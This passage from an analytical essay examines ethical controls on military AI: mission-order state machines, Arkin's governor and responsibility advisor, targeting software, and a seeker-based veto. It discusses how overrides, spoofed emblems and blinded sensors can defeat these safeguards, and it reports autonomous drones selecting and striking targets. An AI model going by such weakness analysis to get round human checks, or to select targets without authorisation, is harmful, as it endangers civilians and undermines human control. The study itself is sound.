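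Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher who has flown the Predator, puts the crew's judgement at the centre of drone ethics. But the argument is strongest for close fighting on land. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a child crouching by the road in a war zone. The child might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from context and behaviour. Software compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and Ramos doesn't think more data will give it judgement: "AI computes; it does not judge." Even if he is right, a machine that only matches patterns could make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. Someone would have to measure the error rates to find out.

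Ramos's own experience also gives some reason to doubt that human judgement is enough. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos concedes that the outcome might have been different if an AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. He still objects to letting the machine make the decision, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, where Welsh wanted to use them.

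A governor might not have helped Ramos. With the same intercepts and sightings, it would have classed the targets as enemy fighters and permitted the attack. Software with the position of every friendly radio might have caught the mistake. A governor therefore adds something only if it has information the person lacks or applies a rule the person would ignore.

Engineers often add redundant parts on purpose, though. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pilot approves one in 100 unlawful attacks and a governor would miss one in ten. If their errors were independent, only one in 1,000 would get past both. But the pilot and the governor may both depend on the same camera, and a broom that looks like a rifle could fool both of them. If the governor also wrongly blocked one in 20 lawful attacks, crews would demand an override and might get used to pressing it.

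### What a live operator needs

The redundancy argument assumes that the operator is really able to judge, which takes time, information, training and the authority to refuse.

The operator needs time to look, think and get a command to the weapon. A drone crew may watch a house for hours, while a sailor facing an incoming missile has seconds. On very slow missions the problem is attention, because nobody can watch an empty sonar display closely for weeks.

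The operator also needs enough information to disagree with the machine, which a bare label such as "frigate" doesn't provide. Training has to cover the machine's typical errors as well as the law, or the operator won't know when to doubt its output.

An operator's authority to refuse depends on both rank and system design. A junior operator may have the formal right to refuse but expect to be punished for using it. An operator on the loop, who has ten seconds to object before the system acts, has less control than one in the loop, whose approval the system needs, even if both see the same information.

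A remotely piloted aircraft can meet all of these conditions, though a crew with little fuel and soldiers calling for help may be short of time. Evidence about operator error is needed to judge how well crews decide even in good conditions. The operators of an untethered underwater vehicle usually lack the information they need, however good they are. The argument for live human judgement therefore supports Welsh's view of the small craft that a submarine's crew would pilot, but it doesn't apply to a vehicle out of contact.

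### Judgement written down in advance

A captain who sends a boat out of radio range still commands it, because the crew has orders. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2017), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that humans can likewise supervise autonomous systems ethically "without constant communications". The commander writes their judgement into orders that the vehicle can follow and that other people can read and test.

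In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) propose writing human judgement into a robot's orders as an alternative to Ronald Arkin's approach, which they say relies on models of moral reasoning that nobody has developed. This is a little unfair because Arkin's prototype used fairly simple logic, but they are right that a robot may not need to reason about ethics. Military units already operate out of contact under rules of engagement, and they mostly manage by following their orders.

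Their vehicle doesn't try to resolve hard cases. Suppose it is following an enemy submarine, which escapes into a marine reserve that the vehicle may not enter. The vehicle either gives up and goes home or refers the decision to a commander, much as a human captain might.

The control software, called the Rational Behavior Model, copies the chain of command on a submarine:

| Level | Counterpart on a crewed submarine | Job |
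|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Chooses the next goal |
| Tactical | Officer of the deck and other watch officers | Carries out the goal, for example by searching an area, and keeps a model of the surroundings |
| Execution | Crew at the controls | Moves the rudder and diving planes and sets the engine speed |

The strategic level doesn't calculate anything or track time or position. It receives a report that the current goal has succeeded, has failed or can't be pursued without breaking an ethical constraint, and it looks up what to do next. The tactical level has to work out which of these is true, so it does all the difficult recognition.

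The strategic level is a finite state machine, which means that it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Here each state is a goal. Brutzman and colleagues use a simple survey mission as their example:

| Goal | Next step if it succeeds | Next step if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
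| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission failed |

No goal leads back to an earlier one, so this mission can unfold in only 18 ways, and an officer can try them all at a keyboard before launch. The program displays a goal, the officer types in whether it succeeded, and the program displays the next one. If any run ends in a way the officer didn't intend, the orders need correcting.

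The researchers then added an ethical check before each goal. In one run, the tester answered that area A couldn't be searched ethically, so the program skipped to area B. When the tester gave the same answer for area B, the program aborted the mission.

The 2013 version counted a breach of a constraint as a failure. Later versions treat it as a third outcome, an "exception", with its own next step. With three outcomes per goal, a mission with five goals and no loops can unfold in at most 3⁵ = 243 ways. The limit is 6,561 for eight goals and about 3.5 billion for twenty, so anyone who wants to test every run by hand has to keep the orders short.

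An officer who has tried every run knows what the vehicle will do after each possible report from the tactical level, which is an advantage over software that reasons from general principles. But a person typed the reports in these tests, so the tests can't show whether the vehicle will report "pirate boat identified" when the boat is a fishing boat.

### Checking orders for contradictions

The researchers also built a Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that lists kinds of things, including missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations allowed between them. Planners write the orders in a structured command language. Software converts them into short three-part statements, for example that goal 1 leads on success to goal 2. Standard reasoning programs then search these statements for conflicts and gaps, such as a goal that the mission never reaches or a constraint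 that the chosen vehicle cannot test.

Checking the vehicle against its constraints is probably the most useful part, because someone must state before launch how the vehicle will detect that it is about to break a rule. But the check depends on that statement being honest and accurate. If a planner declares that the vehicle's sonar can recognise a hospital ship, the ontology cannot test whether it can.

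*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) calls for orders that are coherent, precise, unambiguous and free of internal contradictions. An unlawful order such as "Sink every vessel in the zone" can meet all four criteria, and the software would flag it only if someone had also entered a rule that the order breaks.

### A mission against pirates

The 2020 report works through four naval missions. Two are rescues, and the other two involve an armed vehicle. In the piracy mission, the vehicle operates far from its own ship and protects a merchant vessel from pirates in small boats. The orders themselves, in Brutzman's *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (2019), tell the vehicle to overtake the pirates, warn them, and counterattack if escalation is warranted. The report divides the work roughly like this:

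| Phase | What the vehicle does | What a human does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Leaves its ship | Approves the orders beforehand |
| Search | Looks for the merchant ship and the pirate boats | Monitors when a link is available |
| Approach and track | Follows the boats and classifies each contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | Must confirm the classification |
| Warning | Warns the pirates | Controls the pace of escalation |
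| Attack | Defends the merchant ship if provoked, and stays with it | Must order lethal force before the vehicle uses it |

Brutzman and colleagues give a general pattern in which a vehicle goes on to the next phase after a success, tries to fix the problem or recover after a failure, and holds its position or waits for instructions after an exception. A vehicle that had warned the pirates but had no permission to attack would therefore wait. The same pattern appears in the man-overboard rescue in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), where a vehicle with a technical fault runs a diagnosis, reports the problem and waits for instructions.

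The piracy orders also tell the vehicle to scale back what it is doing when fuel is low. When ammunition is low, the vehicle could fight to the finish or stand in reserve. The report calls this choice an ethical conundrum and leaves it to the people and machines on the mission. Even a carefully planned mission can contain a decision that its planners didn't want to make in advance.

The vehicle may also need to repeat some steps before the pirates give up or attack. These loops weaken the promise of exhaustive testing, which assumes that no goal leads back to an earlier one. The designers recommend limiting the number of repetitions or setting a deadline, but each permitted repetition adds more runs to test.

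The two permission points matter most for the argument. If an officer has to confirm the target and order the attack over a live link, a human has judged the attack, and the written orders mainly got the vehicle into position. But according to the report, supervisors may give their authorisation "either in real-time or in advance", with the permission stored in the vehicle's memory. If they give it in advance, the vehicle decides by itself whether the boat in front of it is one the commander meant.

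In the report's last mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks at once, which is a war crime. In the other, a vehicle checks the signals against other information about the ship and can't fire without a human's permission. It holds fire, reports the threat and starts searching for whoever is responsible.

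The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reckless version does little or nothing to identify the ship and also asks no human, so nobody can tell whether better identification or the human prevented the attack. A more informative test would give both versions the same identification software and only one of them a human. The mission also undercuts the Naval Postgraduate School's claim that telling friend from foe is "much simpler on the ocean than it is on land". That may be true of ordinary traffic, but a competent enemy will try to make identification harder.

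### What the researchers have tested

The Naval Postgraduate School has long sent robots to sea, but without ethical constraints. Its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, was about six feet long and went to sea in the mid-1990s. At the top level it used a general reasoning program, on the theory that replacing a submarine's captain required artificial intelligence. The program worked, but the researchers realised that they couldn't, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission.

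Its successor, Aries, was larger and used finite-state logic. The researchers could go through every possible outcome and prove that its missions were programmed as they intended. Aries completed all its planned missions before they retired it. Brutzman and colleagues say that neither vehicle's software included ethical constraints.

The constraints have so far run only on computers. By 2020 the researchers had demonstrated an eight-phase man-overboard rescue in which a person typed the responses, and they had displayed all four naval missions in their simulator. They wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the full method for every mission. They did not measure how often a real vehicle would misidentify a real ship. The weapons maker Raytheon funded the 2020 report and employed one of its three authors.

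They sensibly propose that a navy qualify each type of vehicle in stages, much as it qualifies sailors. A vehicle would start with rescues close to its ship, then move on to rescues far away, long missions that might need lethal force, and finally missions against an enemy who uses deception. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, a 2018 paper by the same group, also treats thorough simulation, testing and certification as necessary before people can trust such robots at a distance.

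### Borrowing from medicine

An "advance control directive" would apply the idea of a medical advance care directive to weapons. In a care directive, a patient states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide. Before deploying a weapon, a commander would similarly work through what the system may do and under what conditions, and would take responsibility for it. The system would then act within those limits when events moved too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay alert.

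The directive emphasizes deliberation more and format less than the Naval Postgraduate School's orders do. Deliberating in advance addresses a weakness of live control, since a commander with a lawyer, a map and a week to think may judge better than an operator with ten seconds. The directive also leaves a record of who agreed to what.

The analogy has limits. Unlike a patient's directive, a commander's directive governs what happens to other people, who haven't agreed to it. Doctors also interpret a directive when the situation doesn't quite match its wording, whereas a weapon out of contact is limited to the wording and whatever its software can recognise.

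### A drone that chose its own target

In September 2026, news outlets reported that a Swedish drone had picked a target and bombed it during a trial. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the drone needed no human input or outside communications. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, writes that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

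*Без втручання людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relays more details of a January 2026 test. A small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable object in view, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and started it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never intervened.

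Scaleout, the company that made the software, had published its own account in February. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) confirms that a drone found, ranked and pursued targets at Karlskoga in Sweden with no operator involved in the pursuit. Unlike the press reports, it names the drone as the Airolit S1, lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as the target types, and describes a mission without a network connection. It doesn't mention a human-drawn area, an explosive or a hit. The two accounts may describe different flights, so the details of the strike come only from the press reports.

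Scaleout does explain how the drone chooses a target. A small vision model detects vehicles, and the software estimates their positions to within one or two metres. It scores each vehicle using a weighted formula, with criteria that people can set for the mission, and selects the one with the highest score. If a more important target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If it loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

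This is roughly how people can write judgement into orders with current technology. They decided what kinds of target mattered and, if the press reports are right, where the drone could look for them. The drone then selected which vehicle to attack. Scaleout describes software for finding, ranking and chasing targets, but nothing that would stop an attack because it was unlawful. The boundary of the search area was probably enough to protect civilians on a military test range, but it wouldn't be in a town.

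A case from Ukraine is more troubling. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. According to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators believe that the Russian military programs such drones with an approximate target, and that on arrival AI takes over, recognises objects such as propane tanks and steers towards them. If they are right, a human exercised judgement in advance and chose a petrol station, normally a civilian object. Careful formatting and testing would only have made the drone carry out that choice more reliably.

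### Are written orders a governor under another name?

Even a conscientious commander can only write orders for situations that someone has thought of. Suppose the pirates have already moved some of the merchant crew onto their own boats. An officer watching live video would probably see the hostages and hold back. A vehicle with stored permission to attack would fire unless its orders included a rule about hostages and its sensors could recognise them. The commander could add a rule to hold fire if anything unexpected happens, but the vehicle would have to recognise the unexpected, which may be harder than recognising hostages.

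Brutzman and colleagues accept part of this point. They insist that every ethical constraint must have a definite yes-or-no answer, which can come from a supervising human, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. A vehicle out of contact has only its sensors. Its navigation system can determine whether it is inside a permitted zone. Checking that it is at least 1,000 metres from every surface vessel is harder, because it has to detect the vessels first. Following an order to avoid civilians is harder still, because the vehicle has to recognise who is a civilian.

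The method therefore works best when commanders can replace questions about who someone is with questions about place, time and distance. A navy could, for example, restrict attacks to a closed zone after warning all civilian ships to leave. Such orders would be much safer than "attack enemy ships, avoid civilians", but they would rule out many lawful attacks. They would still fail to protect a fishing boat that ignored or never heard the warning.

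Once the vehicle is out of contact, this approach works much like Arkin's governor, which also checks yes-or-no rules against sensor data. The Naval Postgraduate School's version is better in some respects, since it specifies what the vehicle does after a rule stops it, and officers can test every branch of a short mission before launch. An officer has also approved each branch, which makes it easier to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

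The researchers present their work as a way to avoid ethical reasoning by machines, and in a sense it is. But a vehicle with stored permission to fire and constraints on its attack phase still contains a governor, because a governor only has to block attacks that break encoded rules. Writing orders for such a vehicle is therefore a way of building a governor, and probably a better way than trying to encode the laws of war in general. The alternative is to require a live human order for every attack. The vehicle then doesn't need a governor to make up for absent human judgement, but it can't fire when it is out of contact.

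## The case for an advisor that warns the human operator

A person who decides every attack can still forget a rule or overlook a hospital at the edge of the screen. An ethical advisor would warn them without taking over the decision, so it suits a remotely piloted weapon better than a full governor does.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), from Ronald Arkin's project, gives a detailed design for a "responsibility advisor" for weapons that carry a governor. It is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime that one of them committed. Arkin and his colleagues answer him by having particular people accept responsibility before the weapon leaves, and again if they override the governor.

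### Signing for a mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps before launch:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks whether they may run the mission.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software displays the mission's obligations to fire, one at a time in plain language. The operator accepts each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws that applied.
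4. The software displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

The operator therefore reviews every obligation to fire but only the new prohibitions. This makes some sense, because obligations vary by mission, while most prohibitions come from the laws of war and belong in training. But if the rules haven't changed, an operator who trained two years ago could launch the weapon without seeing any prohibitions spelled out.

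A typed name makes it easy to identify who accepted the mission, but blaming that person may still be unfair. An operator might accept "Enemy convoys must be engaged" in good faith, and the software might then mistake a row of buses for army trucks. Sparrow has this kind of case in mind, and the advisor doesn't resolve it. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules and translate them into code, which helps when the fault lies in a rule. They admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to settle every question of blame.

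Most of these steps would make as much sense for a drone pilot as for someone launching an autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues say in their conclusion that the advisor might also be useful for teleoperated robots, though their research didn't focus on those.

### A second pull of the trigger

The advisor also warns the operator during the mission. If the governor blocks an attack and the operator takes direct control to carry it out anyway, the advisor keeps checking the constraints. Before the weapon can fire, the advisor displays a warning that names the constraints the shot seems to violate, and the operator has to pull the trigger a second time to confirm. The advisor also warns the operator if no obligation requires the attack.

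A crew flying a drone by remote control could use the same warnings without the rest of the system. A false alarm would delay them by a second or two, and a correct one might save a hospital whose markings nobody had noticed. The warnings would do much less to stop a crew that had noticed the markings and didn't care, though that crew could no longer claim they hadn't known.

Formally, an override reverses a variable called "permission to fire". Its final value is the exclusive OR of the governor's setting and the operator's override, which means that the weapon can fire if exactly one of the two is "yes":

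| Governor permits the attack | Operator overrides | Weapon can fire | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The governor's refusal stands |
| No | Yes | Yes | The operator forces a forbidden shot |
| Yes | No | Yes | The attack goes ahead |
| Yes | Yes | No | The operator stops a permitted shot |

The logic is neat but a little dangerous if a programmer implements it literally. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop a permitted attack, and a bus then pulls up beside the target, so the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses the governor's refusal and lets the weapon fire. Other safeguards would probably catch this, but separate controls for the two kinds of override would be safer. Arkin seems to have pictured something like that. In an interview for *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, he compared the override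 that stops an attack to a big red button marked "don't shoot".

The system also makes it much easier to stop a shot than to force a forbidden one. One operator can stop a shot immediately, without reading an explanation first. To force a forbidden shot, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The operator must also read and tick off an explanation of each constraint the shot would violate. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

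The difference is reasonable because a crew can often return to a target they wrongly spared, but nobody can undo a wrongful killing. But if the governor misidentifies a rocket launcher as an ambulance, soldiers under fire may have to wait while two people work through a checklist.

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing a shot, and they consider leaving out this kind of override so that operators can't use it to break the law. They write that without it, "the system can only err on the side of not firing". That claim is too strong, because the governor could still permit an attack it should have blocked. Without the override, the software would also no longer be an advisor, because the operator couldn't reject its judgement that an attack is forbidden.

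### The evidence for the responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues report only a feasibility test. In two scenarios, an experimenter played a naive user trying to log on and run a mission. One scenario, which the team also used to demonstrate the governor, involved enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly told the user that the mission required firing on enemy soldiers but that firing on targets near cultural property was forbidden.

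The other scenario came from a video called "Apache Rules the Night". A helicopter crew fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding one. Someone then tells the pilot to kill the wounded man. The researchers imagined a drone on a similar mission, and the advisor displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners of war.

The test shows that the software can display the right text, but not whether an operator would read it carefully or act on it, because the user was an experimenter. The helicopter case is also a problem for the two-key rule. If the instruction came from the pilot's superior, the two people who wanted the shot would hold both keys, and only the prospect of a report to the lawyers might stop them.

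The team planned further experiments on whether advised users follow the laws of war more closely than unadvised ones, but no results seem to have appeared. Arkin and Wagner later worked with two Lockheed Martin researchers on a different kind of advice, which a commander would receive before choosing a weapon. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes scoring a weapon for a particular use. A 0 means the use is illegal, a 1 means it barely complies with the law, and higher numbers are better. Letters mark efforts beyond the legal minimum, such as deliberately reducing civilian deaths. The paper reports no test of whether people given these scores make better decisions.

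### Comparing two views of the same scene

The responsibility advisor displays a warning only when an encoded rule seems to be at stake. Another design is based on "moral perception", knowing the facts that matter morally in a situation. A remote operator sees the battlefield only through sensors and software, which may filter out an important detail or make it hard to find among too much data. The designers worry that an operator who killed the wrong person could escape blame by arguing that the technology had hidden the facts.

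Their solution treats the human and the machine as partners. Both examine the situation at the same time and store their conclusions separately so that the two sets can be compared. If the operator has marked a truck as hostile and the software has classified it as an ambulance, the mismatch gives the operator a reason to look again. The software classifies an object whether or not the operator is working on it too. People divide up the tasks in advance through "working agreements". On a warship, for example, the software might identify the obvious contacts while an officer handles the ambiguous ones.

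This could catch factual errors that a check of the rules would miss. But once an agreement assigns the obvious contacts to the software, the officer may stop looking at them. If the software then wrongly classifies an airliner as an obvious fighter, there may be no second opinion to compare with that classification.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) describes a related trial with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. The software took over some of their work, and the study reports that efficiency rose by 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. The officers liked the division of labour, especially when they had to decide under pressure, and were relieved to hand over the easier tasks.

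The study had only eight officers, and it measured efficiency, not whether they noticed morally important facts or obeyed the law. Some officers said they didn't fully agree with the machine but accepted, understood and respected its interpretation. That might be good teamwork, or the officers might have started to go along with a machine they thought was wrong, in which case comparing their views with the machine's would lose much of its value.

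### What an advisor might display

Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control of drones*, sketch what could appear on an operator's screen. They chose an unarmed reconnaissance drone on a United Nations peace mission because they wanted to stay out of the polarised debate about autonomous weapons. The operator's reports could still lead to an attack, so mistakes would matter. Each of their four sketches draws on a different ethical theory:

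| Theory | What matters most | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences | Bars showing the expected benefits and risks for civilians and troops, over an area and period that the operator can change |
| Deontology | Duties and rights | Duties that probably apply, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and a way to consult a commander |
| Relational ethics | Relationships between people | Who depends on a building, for example the manager of a hospital that also distributes food and water |
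| Virtue ethics | Good character | Virtues relevant to the situation and an exemplary case from an earlier mission |

The relational display is perhaps the most useful addition to Arkin's approach. His collateral damage estimator counts casualties and damaged buildings, but not the people who would lose their clean water if a bomb hit the hospital. A commander considering an attack nearby would want to know about these people.

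The displays are thought experiments, and Steen and colleagues stress that nobody should build them as drawn. They also doubt whether people could use all four perspectives during an operation, and suggest trying them in briefings, debriefings and training. An operator with a minute to decide would probably get more from one clear warning that the building is a hospital.

### Tools already in use

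Current targeting software gives simpler advice, mostly about whether a protected site is nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (2025) describes the Collateral Concern Check from the American data company Palantir. The software searches for places such as schools, hospitals and housing within a distance of the proposed target that commanders set. It always consults the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected civilian facilities, and commanders can add other data. They also decide how many checks the targeting process requires.

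The US Air Force uses another Palantir program, Target Workbench, which helps staff prepare targets. Its optional AI tools scan sources such as photographs, videos and written reports for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding, and confirmed findings can go into the collateral check.

A search like this is far easier to build than Arkin's governor because it doesn't have to recognise a red cross in a blurred picture. But it finds only what somebody has recorded, and the No Strike List can be out of date. Another weakness is that the user sets the distance, and a small enough circle around the target will contain no schools.

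An advisor can search accurately for breaches of the rules and still not address whether to carry out a strike the rules allow. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Houston Cantwell, a retired general who was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when an Army convoy came under fire from a town. The law and the rules of engagement would have allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians and the enemy fire was having little effect, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. An advisor that checked only for breaches would have found none, and a less careful pilot might have taken the lack of a warning as approval.

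Palantir is also the main software contractor for the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of at least one every 86 seconds.

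A school in a former military building was among the places hit, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school had a website and was active on social media. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had picked the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war, and these reports don't establish whether anyone checked the building against a no-strike list. If the records still described the building as military, a check might not have raised a warning. A search that included the school's website might have, which is a good argument for the wider range of sources that Palantir wants to add.

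The pace of the strikes is a problem for any advisor. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but its evidence is about productivity. In one exercise, for example, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS doesn't compare how often the two groups chose the wrong target. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed AI offers is in tension with the need to assess thoroughly who might be nearby. David Deptula, a retired general who likes these tools for counter-insurgency, doesn't expect to use them to stop an invasion of Taiwan, when there might be thousands of targets a day.

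### Athena AI and an Australian experiment

Athena AI, a product of an Australian company, is closer to a true ethical advisor. It looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator when a person or object cannot be a target. It also displays the probability of blast damage and its confidence in each classification. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers worked with lawyers, ethicists and other specialists on a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. One of the paper's authors works for the company, and the paper leaves the system's performance to be assessed in later tests.

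The nearest published test of whether such advice improves decisions is also Australian. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed short videos to trainee officers, 54 in one round and 27 in another. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A person then appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had mock labels like those Athena produces, half of them wrong, and others had no labels.

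| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to one of its two sets of clips, but they match its totals for both sets together.)

The labels made no statistically significant difference, and the trainees' slightly better performance with wrong labels on blurred video is probably chance. The object the person held mattered much more. For one set of clips, the researchers used their model to estimate that a trainee with clear video and a wrong label would decide correctly 94% of the time if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held an oddly shaped camera. In the camera case, the wrong decision was to shoot. An advisor ought to prevent that kind of mistake, but the experiment found no overall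 benefit from the labels.

The test made it hard for the labels to influence the trainees, though. The labels were wrong half the time, so trainees had good reason to ignore them, and many said they stopped trusting them after the first error. The clips were also slow and uncluttered, which gave trainees time to judge the scenes for themselves. An earlier pilot study had suggested that labels do have some influence. For that study, UNSW (2023) planned live scenes with protected symbols in front of a disabled remote weapon.

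The mock labels also described what was on the screen, whereas Arkin's advisor would name the rule at risk and require a second pull of the trigger. Nobody seems to have published a fair test of his idea, which would need warnings that are usually right and operators under some pressure to fire.

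## The case for a weapon that can refuse a human's order

An advisor leaves the final decision to the operator. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose that a weapon should refuse the operator's order in a few clear cases. Weapons with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides a weapon to its target, would check for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If the seeker unexpectedly detected one of these in the target area, the weapon would abort, even though a human chose the target and ordered the attack. Galliott and Scholz call this form of embedded veto minimally-just AI, or MinAI.

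### Why a human in charge might be a reason for a veto

Sean Welsh sees the presence of a human pilot as a reason to leave out ethical software. Galliott and Scholz instead start from the harm people already do with ordinary weapons, such as when a missile strikes a Red Cross facility or a guided bomb hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. They think fear of speculative future AI has distracted people from making current weapons comply better with the law.

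The argument holds even when the operator is careful, because people usually commit to an attack from far away and before the weapon arrives. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, point out that operators who launch a weapon from a great distance may be unable to see a protective emblem at the point of impact. The weapon's seeker views the target later and from closer range. If an ambulance parks beside the target after launch, software in the missile may be the only thing that can still stop the strike.

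The power to veto an order doesn't let a weapon choose whom to attack, so it doesn't make the weapon autonomous in the sense that worries most critics. Galliott and Scholz oppose the campaign to ban autonomous weapons because they read it as a campaign against any AI in weapons. Their reading has some support in a 2017 letter to Australia's prime minister, which called for a stand against "weaponizing AI". But a ban limited to machines that select their own targets would still allow a veto.

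### Less to interpret than in Arkin's governor

Galliott and Scholz put Ronald Arkin's governor at the other end of the scale and call it maximally-just AI, or MaxAI. The two designs differ roughly as follows:

| | Arkin's governor | Embedded veto |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the attack | The robot's own control software | A human |
| Rules | The laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission | A short, fixed list of things not to attack |
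| Proportionality | Estimates the harm and compares it with military necessity | No judgement |
| Duties to attack | At least one must apply | None |
| If no rule is broken | Permits the attack | Leaves the human's order in place |

They argue mainly that a machine with less to interpret has fewer ways to go wrong, especially when two values conflict. A machine that only vetoes, for example, never has to weigh a taxi's passengers against a convoy. They conclude that militaries have a moral duty to develop the minimal version, but that the maximal version goes beyond duty and might even be unethical.

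This comparison slightly overstates the advantages of the veto. Like the veto, Arkin's governor can't start an attack, and both depend equally on getting reliable facts from sensors. Leaving out proportionality removes a very hard judgement, but recognising a surrender is just as hard for a small program as for a large one.

The short list also does not cover many unlawful attacks. A crowded market carries no protective symbol and may not be on any list of protected sites, so the weapon would attack it if ordered to.

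### Only the unexpected counts

An enemy could exploit the weapon's veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon should respond only to the *unexpected* presence of something protected. Before launch, the humans who select the target decide what to do about any emblem they already know is there. The veto covers only what they missed or what has changed since. The weapon also logs each refusal for later review.

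If the first missile refuses to hit the store, staff can ask the Red Cross whether it has a facility there. If the emblem is false, the commander can order another attack and record the emblem as expected, so that the second missile will not refuse. The enemy will have delayed the attack but revealed that it violated the laws of war. Galliott and Scholz add that the military could use surveillance to look for further attempts, because the emblem is so distinctive.

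This works quite well for buildings but badly for a mobile rocket launcher, because the delay may be all its crew needs to move it. The Red Cross may also be unable to say whether a use of the emblem is genuine. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that no central body controls the emblem, and that each user's competent authority decides when and where to display it. An army's field hospital could therefore be genuine without the Red Cross knowing about it.

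The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever records what is expected. A commander who wanted to bomb a real hospital could enter it as expected, and the veto would not stop the strike. As with an advisor's warning, the commander could at least not claim ignorance afterward.

### Damage and deception

An enemy might damage the seeker so that the veto stops working. Galliott and Scholz reply that if the target does this in self-defence, it isn't behaving like a humanitarian object, so the weapon doesn't need the veto. If someone disables the veto to cause a humanitarian disaster, that person commits a crime, and the attackers must already have neglected to check their target.

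The second reply is fair because a weapon whose veto has failed is no more dangerous than one that never had a veto, provided nobody was relying on it. The first reply is weaker because the damage may not come from the target. Troops a street away from a hospital might fire at the missile, and smoke or fog can blind a seeker without anyone intending it. The designer has to decide what the weapon does when its seeker is blinded. If it continues the attack, the veto offers no protection in poor visibility, but if it aborts, the enemy has a good reason to blind it.

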